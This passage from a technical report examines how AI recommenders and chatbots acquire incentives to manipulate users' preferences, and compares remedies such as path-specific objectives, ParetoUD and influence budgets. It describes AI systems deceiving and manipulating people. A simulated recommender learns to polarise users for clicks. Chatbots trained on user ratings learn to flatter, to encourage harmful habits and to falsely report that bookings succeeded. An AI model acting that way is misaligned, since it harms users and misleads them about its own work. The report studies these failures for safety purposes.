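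|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posts | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Inflammatory posts | 2 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Practical guide | 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 7 |

The ordinary agent makes the user angry because that leads to eight clicks. The path-specific agent evaluates the second day as if the user were still calm, so inflammatory posts are worth only five points and the guide is the best choice. A myopic agent would show ordinary posts because they get the most clicks on the first day. The path-specific agent can still plan ahead if the benefit comes through the robust state.

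The agent also responds to moods it did not try to create. If the user arrives angry on the second day because of a bad journey home, it takes the anger as given and shows inflammatory posts.

### Why the incentive disappears

Farquhar and colleagues prove that this objective creates no instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the delicate state. In their general diagram, each delicate state Zₜ₊₁ has incoming arrows from the previous action, the previous robust state and the previous delicate state. The proof deletes the arrows from actions and robust states into delicate states, from the time of the action onwards. Any path from the action to a delicate state must use one of these arrows, so no such path remains. An ICI on Z requires a path from the action through Z to utility, so there is no ICI on Z in the modified graph.

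Deleting only the direct arrows from actions to Z would not be enough, because the path A₀ → S₁ → Z₂ → utility would remain. For example, the agent could get the user to join a quarrelsome discussion group (a change to the robust state), and the group would then make the user angry.

The proof must also connect the modified graph to the four-step calculation. Without the arrows, the delicate state develops as it would under the default action. Every other function in the model therefore takes Z_ā as input instead of the real Z, and the total reward is U_{π, Z_ā, a}. Strictly, a path-specific effect is the difference between this total and the total under the default. In the recommender example, subtracting the default's 6 points from each total gives 0, −1 and 1, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

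MONA, the myopic method that Farquhar and colleagues proposed later, breaks the same kind of path by removing the later rewards, rather than the action's effect on the person as the path-specific method does.

The incentive is absent only from the graph used in training, so the agent may still anger real users as a side effect.

### Filling in the default values

The designer needs values for the delicate state under the default. Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to get them:

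| Method | Value used for the delicate state | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What would follow from a trusted default policy | The designer can simulate the whole system |
| State baseline | What a rule about the state's usual development predicts | The designer knows how the state tends to change |
| Fixed state | Its value at the time of the decision | The state changes little |

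They consider the policy baseline the most principled and the other two rough substitutes. All three remove the ICI even if the values are inaccurate, because the values do not depend on the agent's action. Inaccurate values can still lead to bad behaviour, since the agent is then planning for a user who differs from the real one.

Several of the methods discussed earlier are versions of this one. Optimising the current reward function amounts to using a fixed state, and a counterfactual reward learner uses a policy baseline. Decoupled approval, in which the agent asks for feedback on an action it did not take, also uses a policy baseline, but its default policy is the policy being trained. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the usual convergence results require default values that do not depend on the current policy. Decoupled approval does not meet this condition, and an agent trained with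 it could learn to convert Bob, as shown earlier.

### A blocked path and a drifting readership

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method in a tiny environment where an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

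An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10 points. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person will stay where they are, so it values the short path at zero and takes the long one. The researchers also kept a separate score, which neither agent used, that subtracts 11 points for pushing. By that measure, the ordinary agent gets −1 and the path-specific agent gets 1.

Farquhar and colleagues then gave the path-specific agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident and then took the short path, since the person was already there. It averaged 1.43 points of reward and 0.9 on the separate score. An agent that never took the short path would have scored lower on both. They regard this flexibility as desirable in many cases. It is less desirable in a recommender, which could anger a user by accident and then exploit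 the anger.

The second test used the simulated news recommender of Krueger and colleagues, in which readers become more interested in whatever they are shown. Farquhar and colleagues treated readers' preferences as delicate and their loyalty to the service as robust, on the grounds that a recommender may fairly earn loyalty by being good. Because the long-term incentive in this simulation comes from selection among the learners, the researchers changed only the scores used for selection, calculating them as if readers had default preferences. They tried three defaults:

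- the readers' starting preferences
- preferences simulated under random recommendations
- a rule that makes each reader's favourite topic slightly more appealing at every step

Over 100 runs, all three versions reduced the drift in preferences compared with ordinary selection, and the one based on random recommendations did slightly better than the others. Accuracy fell only a little, loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment, looked effective at first because it slowed learning. It later made the learners more accurate, which caused more drift.

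However, preferences still drifted under every method, including the one that removed the incentive to change readers. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated readers come to like what they see. Accurate recommendations caused more, because an accurate system keeps showing a reader the same topic.

The method would be safe only if readers' preferences were stable. The simulated readers' preferences are not, and nobody knows how to prove stability for real users. Farquhar and colleagues had no separate score for this test because they didn't know which changes in preferences would be desirable. We can therefore conclude that the method reduced drift, but not that the remaining drift was harmless. The simulation also gave the researchers the readers' exact preferences, which no real recommender has.

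### Changing only the scores

Carroll and colleagues examine a similar objective, natural-shift reward, and find the same idea in Farquhar and colleagues' formula. It scores each step using the cognitive states the person might have had if the agent had done nothing:

U_NS(ξ) = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

The inner sum averages over the possible cognitive states at step t, weighted by their probability under inaction. Unlike initial reward, this standard can change as the person would have changed if the agent had done nothing. If Bob is already influenced when the agent starts, he would recover after one step of inaction, so influenced Bob scores only the first step and natural Bob scores the rest. Over ten steps, the best policy shows him one conspiracy video and then leaves him alone, for a total reward of 100 + 9 × 10 = 190. Optimizing initial reward would have kept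 him influenced throughout.

The improvement depends on planning all ten steps at once. If the agent replans at every step from Bob's current state, influenced Bob always scores the next action, so the agent keeps showing him videos and he never recovers. Carroll and colleagues list the same behaviour for a replanning agent. The path-specific method also has this problem, because it takes the current delicate state as given each time it evaluates an action.

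The two objectives differ in how they use the imagined person. The path-specific calculation uses the default values in every function in the model, including those for the user's behaviour and the agent's later actions. Natural-shift reward uses them only to score the real trajectory, in which the changed person decides what to click on.

Suppose that every version of the user in the two-day example gives each click one point. Natural-shift reward then counts the real clicks, so the three options earn 6, 8 and 7 points, as they do for the ordinary agent, and the agent shows inflammatory posts. The behaviour and later-action routes both remain open. Natural-shift reward removes the direct incentive in Bob's case only because his state has no effect on the world and only the scoring route matters there.

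Averaging over possible states causes another problem. Suppose that, if the agent does nothing, a friend has a 50% chance of converting Bob before the second step. At that step, the agent gives natural and influenced Bob equal weight, whichever he actually is. A conspiracy video scores (−100 + 100)/2 = 0 and doing nothing scores (10 − 100)/2 = −45, so the agent shows the video even if Bob is still natural.

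Natural-shift reward also leads to a bad outcome for Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. If the agent left him alone, he would keep that ambition, so the method scores every step by his ambitious preferences and the agent keeps pushing him into poetry. The path-specific method leads to the same outcome if the designer treats his attitude as delicate and his career as robust.

The news and clickbait example shows how much the best policy can depend on the default. With the earlier numbers, a trusting reader scores news at 10 and clickbait at 12, while a disillusioned reader scores them at 2 and 0. The table gives the best policy under natural-shift reward for two defaults, when the agent plans all ten steps at once.

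| Default | Who scores the steps | Best policy | What the real reader's scores add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | The trusting reader | Clickbait ten times | 12 |
| Clickbait | The trusting reader once, then the disillusioned reader | Clickbait once, then news | 94 |

With news as the default, clickbait scores a total of 120 under the objective, but the real reader is disillusioned after the first item and gives the other nine nothing. Clickbait would treat the reader worse if it were actually shown, yet using it as the default leads to much better service, because the objective then scores items as a disillusioned reader would, and that reader is stricter.

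### What experiments cannot reveal

Path-specific objectives need a causal model of the user, and experiments alone cannot supply it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments generally cannot identify path-specific effects that extend beyond a single step.

The difficulty arises when the action affects a robust variable that influences the reward in two ways, once through the delicate state and once without it. The calculation needs the variable's value under the real action for one route and its value under the default for the other. (The paper takes this condition from a theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl but prints it with a stray "no", which reverses the meaning. Its own example makes the intended version clear.)

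Suppose half of users finish an ordinary video and half finish a personalised one. Anyone who finishes the video they are shown becomes a fan of the channel. The next day, the recommender earns a point for each user who finished the video and is a fan. Whether a user is a fan is delicate state, and the ordinary video is the default.

To score the personalised video, the designer needs the share of users who would finish it and would also have become fans after the ordinary one. That share is 50% if the same people would finish both videos, and zero if different people would finish each. A randomised experiment could not distinguish these two cases, however many users took part, because in both it would find that half of each group finished their video.

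In a simulator, the designer can rerun the same user with a different action and get an exact answer, but that answer is only as accurate as the simulated user. Farquhar and colleagues add that weaker assumptions could at least bound the effect in some cases. Here the experiment shows that the answer is between zero and 50%.

Medical statisticians use a one-step version of the method, which avoids this difficulty. *Semi- and non-parametric approaches to individualized treatment regimes* (2026) gives a rule for choosing a patient's treatment while holding one of the treatment's effects at the value it would have under a reference treatment. It describes an earlier application in which researchers looked for the antiretroviral therapy that would most improve patients' CD4 counts, a measure of immune health. They held adherence at its reference level to compare the drugs' effects apart from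 how reliably patients take them.

For longer sequences, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes methods that split a policy's long-run effect into a direct part and a part that passes through an intermediate variable. The survey recommends these methods mainly where the action first changes something observable, such as whether someone takes a supplement after an app reminds them. To use them on a recommender, its designer would need records of what users believe and want.

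Delicate states are hard to measure, and defining them takes judgement. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. A designer would have to decide which layers are delicate, and an action that changes one may well change the others. Kanwal and Tran also cite evidence that the wording and order of survey questions affect the preferences people express, so measuring a delicate state may alter it.

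The designer must also choose which system the graph describes. For the actor-critic systems discussed earlier, *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) proves that, in a one-step case, a simpler model with a single agent pursuing the reward is a valid description. The incentive to control the world is visible in that model, but a designer who tested the actor and the critic separately might conclude that there was no such incentive to remove.

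### Losing the helpful influence too

Cutting every causal path through the person's mind also removes the agent's reason to teach the person or persuade them honestly. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) demonstrate this with two small games in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*.

In the first, a signaller is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise. It either defends or retreats. An opponent sees this choice and wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for the action that suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. If the opponent attacks only those who retreat, a signaller that always defends, bluffing when it is weak, earns 2.9 points on average, while an honest one earns 2.8. Sahbane and colleagues removed the signaller's influence on the opponent's decision during training.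 The signaller then learned only from the point for the suitable action, and it became honest.

In the second game, the signaller knows a number from 0 to 2 and sends a message to another player, who bets on the number. The signaller can affect its reward only through that bet. It usually gains from a correct bet, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong one. When the path through the other player's decision was removed, nothing the signaller did affected its reward, so all policies were equally good and it learned nothing.

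Sahbane and colleagues compared this with shielding, in which training accepts a better policy only if a check finds no deception. The shielded agent learned to report the number honestly. Their check tries every possible situation, which is practical only in games this small. The method also needs a safe policy to start from. The games last only one step, and the other player's strategy never changes.

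The second game resembles tutoring. If a tutor's reward is the pupil's exam result and the designer treats the pupil's whole mind as delicate, no lesson can raise the tutor's score. The designer could instead treat the pupil's knowledge as robust and their values as delicate, which would again give the tutor a reason to teach. But a history lesson may change both, and under the path-specific method the tutor would have no reason to care how the lesson changed the pupil's values.

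## Limiting influence or allowing only what every self accepts

A path-specific objective takes away the agent's reason to change a person, but it still allows changes that come about as side effects. A designer who wants to exclude those as well can restrict what happens to the person, whatever the agent's reasons. Carroll and colleagues propose a design of this kind, constrained real-time reward. The agent maximises

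E_π[Σ R_{θₜ}(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)], subject to P(ξ^θ | π) = P(ξ^θ | π_noop).

The agent maximises ordinary real-time reward, but it may use only policies under which the person's cognitive state develops with exactly the same probabilities as if the agent did nothing.

### A ban on influence

This objective cannot create an influence incentive, because such an incentive exists only if every optimal policy influences the person, and no permitted policy does. The constraint also rules out influence that is not deliberate. For example, the agent that follows a coin toss had no direct incentive to change Bob but was almost certain to do so. Under the constraint, it has to do nothing at every step, so its average score over ten steps falls from 10 points to 5.

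The ban is complete only if the sequence ξ^θ includes the person's final state, which the printed definition leaves out. Without it, the recommender that chooses between news and clickbait could show clickbait at the last step, since that changes only the state the constraint doesn't cover. Carroll and colleagues list news at every step as the best policy, which is correct only if the final state is included.

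The constraint forbids influence but doesn't remove the reward for it. Over ten steps, converting Bob would still earn 800 points, while leaving him alone would earn 100. If "influence" still counts as an action the agent could take, the agent has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on Bob's state. None of this matters if the constraint holds perfectly. In practice, a designer would have to enforce it with some measurement of θ, perhaps a survey, and the agent would then gain by changing Bob in ways the measurement doesn't detect.

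The condition has another loophole because, like the broad definition of influence, it depends only on probabilities. If half of all users would become conspiracy theorists anyway, an agent could satisfy the condition and still earn more reward by making the half who watch the most videos the ones who do.

The main drawback is that the agent can do very little. For Bob, and for Diana with her AI personal trainer, every action except inaction changes the person at the next step, so inaction is the only permitted policy. In all the examples that Carroll and colleagues tabulate, the constrained optimum is the default action. The agent has something to optimise only if several actions affect the person in the same way. A recommender could pick the better of two news items that left the reader equally trusting, and an assistant that fills in tax returns might have many choices like this. A tutor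 has almost none, since teaching a pupil anything changes the pupil's mind in a way that inaction would not.

The constraint also protects bad changes, so an agent that makes someone less likely to develop a gambling problem breaks the rule.

### Estimating and penalising changes in preferences

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), proposes penalizing influence rather than forbidding it. Before deploying a new recommender, a company would forecast how the system would change its users. The forecast has to come from records of past use, which show what each user saw and chose but not what the user's preferences were.

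The method represents preferences at step t as a vector uₜ and an item as a vector x. Engagement with the item is the dot product uₜ·x, which is high when the two vectors point the same way. The method also assumes that people choose by a known rule, in which the chance of picking an item rises exponentially with engagement and in proportion to how common that kind of item is in the list.

A neural network takes a user's history as input and outputs a probability distribution over their next preferences. The choice rule converts this distribution into a prediction of the user's next choice, and the network is trained by comparing that prediction with the actual choice. The data never includes the preferences themselves, but the network has to learn how they change in order to predict choices well.

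To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers draw a list from it, sample a choice from the network's prediction, add both to the history, and repeat. The average over many such runs is the expected drift. Since the old recommender has already affected existing users, a second network estimates their initial preferences, and a third predicts how those preferences would have changed under a different recommender.

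The designer must then decide which changes to trust. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues use two "safe shifts": no change, and the change that would occur under random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. They would rather use the preferences of someone who could take in all available content, but nobody can collect data on such a person.

For each trusted version of the user, the penalty is

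D = Σ E[uₜ·xₜ − uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ·xₜ].

This is how much more the real user engages with the chosen items than the trusted version would have. Subtracting the two penalties from engagement, with weights ν₁ and ν₂, gives

Σ E[(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) uₜ·xₜ + ν₁ u₀·xₜ + ν₂ uₜʳᵃⁿᵈ·xₜ].

The three terms are real-time reward, initial reward and a form of natural-shift reward. The penalty therefore adds the evaluations of two other versions of the person to the score, rather than measuring how much the person has changed.

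Suppose all three terms have equal weight and Bob starts out natural, so both trusted versions of him are natural. Once he is influenced, another conspiracy video scores 100 − 100 − 100 = −100, while each step scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 if the agent has left him alone. The agent therefore doesn't convert him. But if influenced Bob gave each video 300 instead of 100, his reward would outweigh the other two terms, and every video after the first would score 300 − 100 − 100 = 100. Over ten steps, the agent would earn −300 + 900 = 600 by converting him and 300 by leaving him alone, so it would convert him.

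### What the penalty did in simulation

The researchers tested the method on simulated users, because no real dataset contains people's true preferences. Preferences and items were directions on a circle, and users started at around 130°. Users tended to adopt preferences that they expected their feed to satisfy, a rule adapted from an economic model. Their choices were more predictable when their preferences were near 80°, and most predictable near 270°. Predictable users pick items closer to their tastes and so produce more engagement, which gave a recommender an incentive to move users towards 270°. Under random recommendations, users mostly drifted towards 80° instead.

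The researchers trained the networks on 7,500 ten-step histories and checked them on another 2,500. To isolate the effect of the penalty, they first trained the recommenders directly on the simulated users, using exact calculations of the users' preferences. The penalised versions gave the three terms equal weight. The table shows total scores averaged over 1,000 runs. The totals differ slightly from the sums of their parts because of rounding.

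| Recommender | Real user's engagement | Same items, starting preferences | Same items, preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, from items that its users would not have cared for before they changed. The penalty lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28 and led the recommender to show items that users would have cared for from the start. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30%, which a company might not consider slight.

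In the last row, the items also scored higher under the users' starting preferences (6.21) than under their current ones (5.28). Serving past preferences better than current ones is the characteristic fault of initial reward. The "distance" from the starting preferences is then negative, and the objective rewards the recommender for this.

A real company would have to train on the learned model of its users. When the researchers trained recommenders this way and scored them with the true preferences, the penalised long-horizon recommender had a sum of 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. Scoring with the learned model ranked the two correctly but gave the unpenalised one 7.17, more than twice its true score. The learned model seems good enough to show which of two recommenders is worse, but not to check whether a recommender stays within a fixed limit.

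The sums can't show that the penalty makes people better off, because the penalised recommenders were trained on the same sum used to evaluate them in the table. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues also chose a setting in which a recommender would gain by manipulating people, and they acknowledge that not every real setting is like that. The assumed choice rule is another weakness. Some errors in it show up as worse predictions of what users choose, but when different preferences produce the same choices, no one could distinguish them from a record of those choices.

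### An influence budget

Kanwal and Tran would set a limit instead of a price. With Δ_θ(t; π, π₀) as the distance between the person's expected preferences under the agent's policy and under a baseline, they permit a policy only if

Σ Δ_θ(t; π, π₀) ≤ B, and Δ_θ(t; π, π₀) ≤ δ_max at every step t.

The agent chooses the permitted policy with the highest estimated well-being. B is a budget for the whole interaction. The cap δ_max is meant to limit the speed of change, on the view that large or rapid changes are the worrying ones.

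As written, the cap limits Δ_θ, the person's distance from the baseline at step t, rather than how fast the person changes. With a cap of 0.1, an agent may move someone by 0.1 in a single step but not by 0.01 a step for eleven steps. To limit speed, the cap would have to apply to the change from one step to the next.

A lasting change also counts against the budget at every step. If a tutor gives a pupil a permanent interest in mathematics, and this change has a distance of 0.1 from the baseline, a budget of 1 runs out after ten steps, even if nothing else changes. An agent with a fixed budget would therefore do better to postpone its influence or choose influence that wears off, which is an odd incentive for a tutor.

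The weakness of comparing only *expected* preferences, noted earlier, is more serious here. Suppose the designer estimates well-being by real-time reward, counts natural Bob as 0 and influenced Bob as 1, and sets B = 1 and δ_max = 0.1 over ten steps. The agent can follow a policy that, with 10% probability, converts Bob at the first step and keeps him converted, and otherwise leaves him alone. His expected state is then 0.1 after each step, so the policy meets both limits exactly. Its expected reward is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 800 = 170, compared with 100 for inaction. Among a million users like Bob, the policy would turn about 100,000 into committed conspiracy theorists, which would use the same budget as moving every user a tenth of the way.

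A designer could repair this by limiting how far each person moves. But Kanwal and Tran only sketch the budget and give no theorem or experiment showing that a policy within it is safe. Even a repaired budget would limit only the amount of influence. An agent with a poor estimate of well-being would use its whole budget on whatever changes raised that estimate most.

### Asking every self

Budgets and bans count a welcome change against the agent just as much as an unwelcome one. Carroll and colleagues propose a test that can allow influence if the person would accept it in every cognitive state they might reach. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π when R_θ scores every step. The policy is unambiguously desirable (UD) if

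EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ.

Inaction always passes, since it is as good as itself. To rule out inaction when something better is available, Carroll and colleagues add Pareto efficiency, which requires that no other UD policy be at least as good for every self and better for at least one. They call the combination ParetoUD. Like the definition of normative ambiguity, it doesn't require comparing one self's scores with another's.

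Their example is Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. An AI system can encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck, and the horizon is one step. The following numbers are invented but fit the preferences in the example.

| Who does the scoring | Leave Taylor stuck | Encourage cooking | Encourage teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor, stuck | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Taylor as a cook | 0 | 10 | 5 |
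| Taylor as a teacher | 0 | 5 | 10 |

No policy is best for all three selves, so the case is normatively ambiguous. But all three prefer either career to being stuck, so encouraging either one is UD, and inaction is not Pareto efficient. The cook and the teacher disagree about which career is better, so neither option dominates the other and both satisfy ParetoUD.

The test therefore requires the system to influence Taylor but doesn't specify the direction. Carroll and colleagues suggest that methods from social choice theory, the study of how to combine different people's preferences, could be used to share the gains fairly among the selves. Some of those methods would compare one self's points with another's, which ParetoUD was designed to avoid. Without a method for sharing the gains, the choice of direction is arbitrary, and a company could let a cookery school pay to make it.

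### How one self can block everything

Suppose some action could also leave Taylor bitter about all outside advice. This bitter self scores either kind of encouragement at −1 and being left alone at 0. Both policies then fail the test, as does any random mixture of them, so only inaction is left. The bitter self loses just one point while the others gain five or ten, but under this test one self's gain can't offset another's loss.

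Every reachable self also has a veto, however unlikely that self is, including one that could arise only under a policy no sensible designer would use. An agent that *could* make Taylor bitter is therefore not allowed to help, even if neither kind of encouragement would ever make Taylor bitter. More capable agents can bring about more states of mind, so they tend to face more vetoes. Adding unreachable selves, such as an ideally informed Taylor, makes the UD test stricter but makes Pareto efficiency easier to satisfy, because a rival policy must then be acceptable to more selves.

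The designer could exclude the bitter self as unreasonable, but would then be deciding which selves count, as with privileged reward. The designer would also need to find out what selves who don't yet exist would say. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning the reward function for each state from other people who are already in it, assuming that people in the same state evaluate things alike. For Bob, this would mean asking existing conspiracy theorists, which would give them a veto over what the system may do for him.

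ParetoUD selects the default action in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues tabulate. Kanwal and Tran object that it would probably recommend inaction in most real cases too, because inaction is always unambiguously desirable. That reason isn't enough by itself, since Pareto efficiency rules out inaction whenever every self would gain from something else, as in Taylor's case. But the prediction seems right for any system whose users could change in many ways. Carroll and colleagues accept that the test is conservative, and reply that if a system can do nothing unambiguously good, its designers should perhaps ask whether to build it.

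How well the test protects users depends on the default. If the news recommender's default is clickbait, the trusting reader, who rates clickbait above news, vetoes any switch to news, so ParetoUD keeps the clickbait.

ParetoUD can also allow a change that hurts the person. In one of the exceptions to inaction, a man always drinks one unit of water less than he aims to. Carroll and colleagues list making him anxious about dehydration as optimal under ParetoUD. He then drinks two units a day instead of one, and both his original and anxious selves prefer two. The anxiety lowers the anxious self's score for every policy by the same several points, so it doesn't affect which policy that self prefers. No self can therefore object to the change that made him anxious, even though each can express a preference about how much water he drinks.

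### Why the numbers do not separate Bob from Diana

Bob and Diana have the same reward numbers and transitions. Over ten steps, optimizing real-time reward converts Bob and keeps nudging Diana, while optimizing constrained real-time reward or ParetoUD leaves both alone. None of the three objectives both protects Bob and helps Diana.

Carroll and colleagues turn this into a general argument by imagining a single decision process that begins at random in either Bob's situation or Diana's. They conclude that if natural Bob and energised Diana are the right judges, any objective U(ξ) must behave wrongly in one of the two situations. As stated, this conclusion is too strong, because U can be any function of the trajectory, which records the world state. If the world state shows which situation the agent is in, the designer can score the two situations differently.

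As noted earlier, no objective built only from the reward functions and the transitions can distinguish cases in which these are the same. ParetoUD can also fail to distinguish cases with different numbers. With two selves and two actions, it treats all cases alike in which the earlier self prefers inaction and the later self prefers influence. Joining a cult and giving up smoking can both fit this pattern.

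### Preferences about how one changes

An obvious reply is that the reward functions leave out how much Bob and Diana care about what they become. Carroll and colleagues agree that their argument relies partly on this incomplete description. They suggest that future versions of the DR-MDP could include meta-preferences by letting each reward function also score changes from one cognitive state to another.

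Suppose we enrich the rewards so that tired Diana still values a nudge at −100 but values becoming energised at 150. Over a single step, the nudge is then worth 50 to her, compared with 10 for inaction. Energised Diana already preferred nudges, and we can assume that she doesn't regret the change. Both selves now accept the nudge, so ParetoUD selects it, which helps Diana. Natural Bob values becoming a conspiracy theorist at −50, which brings his total for the influence action to −150, so he still refuses it and the same rule protects him.

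In this one-step case, the designer could have got the same result without meta-preferences. The nudge always energises Diana, so her score for the nudge could have included the value of that change from the start. This reply implies that the original numbers were wrong. Carroll and colleagues answer that reward learning could quite plausibly return the same numbers for both people, because the scores will omit anything the questions fail to capture. In longer problems, the extra term does more, because it can value a change once, however often the action recurs, and would let the water drinker's original self object to becoming anxious.

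The solution works for Diana because her two selves agree about the change. If tired Diana instead did not want to become a person who exercises, she might assign the change −50, as Bob does to his conversion. Energised Diana is glad that she changed, and influenced Bob sees his conversion as an awakening, so the two cases would match again, including in their meta-preferences. Some people would still side with energised Diana and natural Bob. Asking each self to judge the other's meta-preferences would only reproduce the disagreement at a higher level.

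Kanwal and Tran instead use meta-preferences to limit which policies the agent may consider. One limit restricts how dissatisfied the person may be, at the end, with the course of events. It would count against an assistant that pushed Derek into a life of poetry he hates, but not against one that converted Bob, since Bob is perfectly content after being influenced. Another limit forbids the agent from increasing the expected factual error in beliefs that shape the person's preferences. This limit separates the original cases, provided that the conspiracy theories are false and the trainer tells Diana nothing untrue. It succeeds because it depends on whether what each person has come to believe is true, a fact that neither person's reward function contains.

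Kanwal and Tran restrict that limit to factual error and exclude moral disagreement, so it doesn't cover cases where an agent changes someone's political values or ambitions without telling them anything false. The designer could ask people in advance which such changes they would welcome, much as Alice gave instructions about unhealthy food. But their answers may depend on when the designer asks, since Diana may answer differently on the couch than after a run.

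## Evidence from simulations, language models and deployed systems

The incentives described so far follow from definitions and small, mostly invented examples. These show which behaviour would earn the most reward, but not whether training would produce that behaviour or whether real people change in the way the examples assume.

An agent's feedback can improve for three reasons that are easy to confuse. The agent may exploit a judgement the person already has, for example by praising the poems of someone who likes praise. It may deceive the person about what it has done. Or it may change what the person wants. Only the last is influence on preferences, though a thumbs-up looks the same in all three cases. (Deception still changes θ, which includes beliefs.)

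Establishing an incentive also takes more evidence than establishing an effect. A direct influence incentive requires two causal links: the agent's actions change the person, and that change increases the agent's reward. A shift in people's views after a month with a product supports only the first link. Higher user ratings for flattering answers support neither, because the users may have liked flattery all along.

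### A recommender that polarises its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, built both links into a simulation and tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning would take advantage of them. Their recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It earns a point for each click. The five simulated users start with these chances of clicking:

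| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the simulation multiplies that user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, capping the chance at 75%. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way, and centrists do not change. The rule greatly simplifies a finding from research on real social media users that exposure to opposing views can make people more partisan.

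The recommender observes only how many posts it has shown from each source and how many the user has clicked, not these probabilities. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained it with basic Q-learning because it provably converges to the best policy, while the neural-network version used in industry might reach a harmless policy by accident.

With a left-wing user, the trained recommender spends most of the first quarter on centrist and left-wing posts, which reveal the user's leaning. In the second quarter it mostly shows right-wing posts, though the user rarely clicks on them. It then shows mainly left-wing posts until the end. With right-wing users, it follows the same sequence with left and right swapped. It shows centrists, whom it cannot polarise, what they like. The same pattern appeared with users whose profiles were absent from training.

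In the second quarter the recommender gives up clicks now for more clicks later, the same trade that makes converting Bob worthwhile. If the chance of clicking counts as a preference, this is influence on preferences. It works through the behaviour route, because a click is always worth one point and only the user's tendency to click changes. Kasirzadeh and Evans make a similar point when they classify the user as part of the recommender's environment rather than its reward function. This is why several remedies for reward tampering do not apply to influence on users.

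The gain depends on how strongly people react, and Kasirzadeh and Evans say only that the factor averages more than 1. Showing a strong-left user 30 left-wing posts gets 12 clicks on average. If each right-wing post raised that user's interest in left-wing posts by 10%, showing seven right-wing posts and then 23 left-wing ones would get 0.7 + 23 × 0.75, or about 18. If each raised it by only 2%, showing the right-wing posts first would lose more clicks than it gained.

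Kasirzadeh and Evans also hand-wrote a comparison policy that recommends the first ten posts at random and then sticks with whichever source has done best. They find it worrying that training kept producing the polarising policy when this safer one got nearly as much reward. But about a third of the random posts come from the side the user opposes, so the comparison policy also polarises users, though less. It therefore doesn't establish how much reward a recommender could get without polarising anyone.

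The simulation shows that an algorithm can discover this kind of influence from click counts alone, with no model of anyone's opinions. It is not evidence that real users would reward the strategy, because the designers supplied the rule that made it succeed. The same is true of the simulated news service of Krueger and colleagues and the preference-shift simulation of Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, both described earlier.

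### Chatbots trained on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* applies a similar test to language models. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta that already had safety training. Another copy of the model played the user and rated replies from 1 to 10 in three of the four settings, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did so in the fourth. After each round of conversations, the researchers labeled the best-rated sixteenth thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process with the new version.

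| Setting | What earns a good rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Approval of a harmful habit the user wants to continue | To encourage the habit |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's views | To agree with even extreme views |
| Booking a trip or a table | No mention that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
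| Advice on a risky action | The user takes the action and enjoys it | To leave out the dangers |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the chatbot could discover it only through random variation in its replies. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

In the therapy and politics settings, the chatbot exploits what users already want to hear. Each conversation lasts for a single reply, so the chatbot can't earn reward in a later turn by changing the user. The false booking confirmations are deception, but when the chatbot asks whether the user really wants to go to New York in this weather, it is trying to change a preference, though a minor one.

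The advice setting comes closest to the incentive this report examines. The user is undecided about, for example, gambling online. The chatbot's first reply affects whether they gamble, and users who gambled and enjoyed it give better ratings afterwards. Both causal links are therefore present, but the researchers built in the second and call that part of the set-up unrealistic. The user's beliefs about the risks may also change more than their taste for gambling.

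The researchers call all this "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as a change of values. They think the chatbot exploits a flaw in the user's existing reward function, though they accept that the mathematics would also allow this to be described as tampering. They tried conversations of up to ten steps, in which slower influence might have developed. Harmful behaviour was not much more common than with one or two steps, which they attribute to unstable training. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about gradual changes in what people want.

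### A susceptible minority

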